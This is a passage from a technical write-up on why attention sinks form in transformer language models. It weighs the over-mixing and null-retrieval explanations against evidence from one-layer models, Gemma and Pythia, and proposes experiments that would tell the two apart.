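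The over-mixing and null-retrieval accounts can both be true of the same model. Training may favour quiet heads because they limit the spread of information, and a head may stay quiet by attending to an empty token. But the two accounts differ on when sinks should form.

| Situation | Null retrieval alone | Over-mixing alone |
|---|---|---|
| More layers, everything else equal | No particular change | More or stronger sinks |
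| Longer training texts | A higher sink logit, but not necessarily a larger share of attention | A larger share of attention on the sink |
| A single layer | Sinks in heads that are useful only at some tokens | Little need for sinks |
| A head that is useful at every token | No sink | Possibly a sink, if the network is deep |

No experiment described so far varies depth alone in a language model. Ran-Milo's small softmax models provide weak evidence against the over-mixing explanation, since every head in the two-layer model had a sink but some heads in the four-layer model had none. But the number of heads also changed, and four layers may be too few for mixing to become a problem. A direct test would be to train models with 4, 16 and 64 layers and the same width, heads and data. To test the effect of context length, one could repeat Barbero and colleagues' experiment and measure each model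 at the length it was trained on.

The evidence from one-layer models favours null retrieval. Guo and colleagues and Ran-Milo trained such models, and strong sinks formed in them. Tokens mix only once in these models, so the sinks can't have formed to prevent repeated mixing. But both training tasks require a head to be dormant at most positions, so the results show only that sinks can form without over-mixing. A deep language model may form them both for null retrieval and to limit mixing.

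There is much less evidence about heads with nothing to suppress. One head in Gemma's first layer attends to the previous token, whatever that token is, so it does not need a sink. This fits null retrieval, but this is only one head, and a network could limit mixing by silencing other heads. A better test would be to train a deep model on a task in which every head is useful at every position. If sinks still formed, null retrieval could not explain them.

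Sink strength also varies with the input. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues compared the prompts that produced the strongest and weakest sinks in Pythia 410M. Mixing in the early layers was almost the same for both groups, but sink strength differed in the middle and last layers. If sinks only had to keep mixing below some limit set by the network's depth, it would be unclear why they vary this much between prompts. Null retrieval could explain the variation, because different texts contain different things for a head to find.
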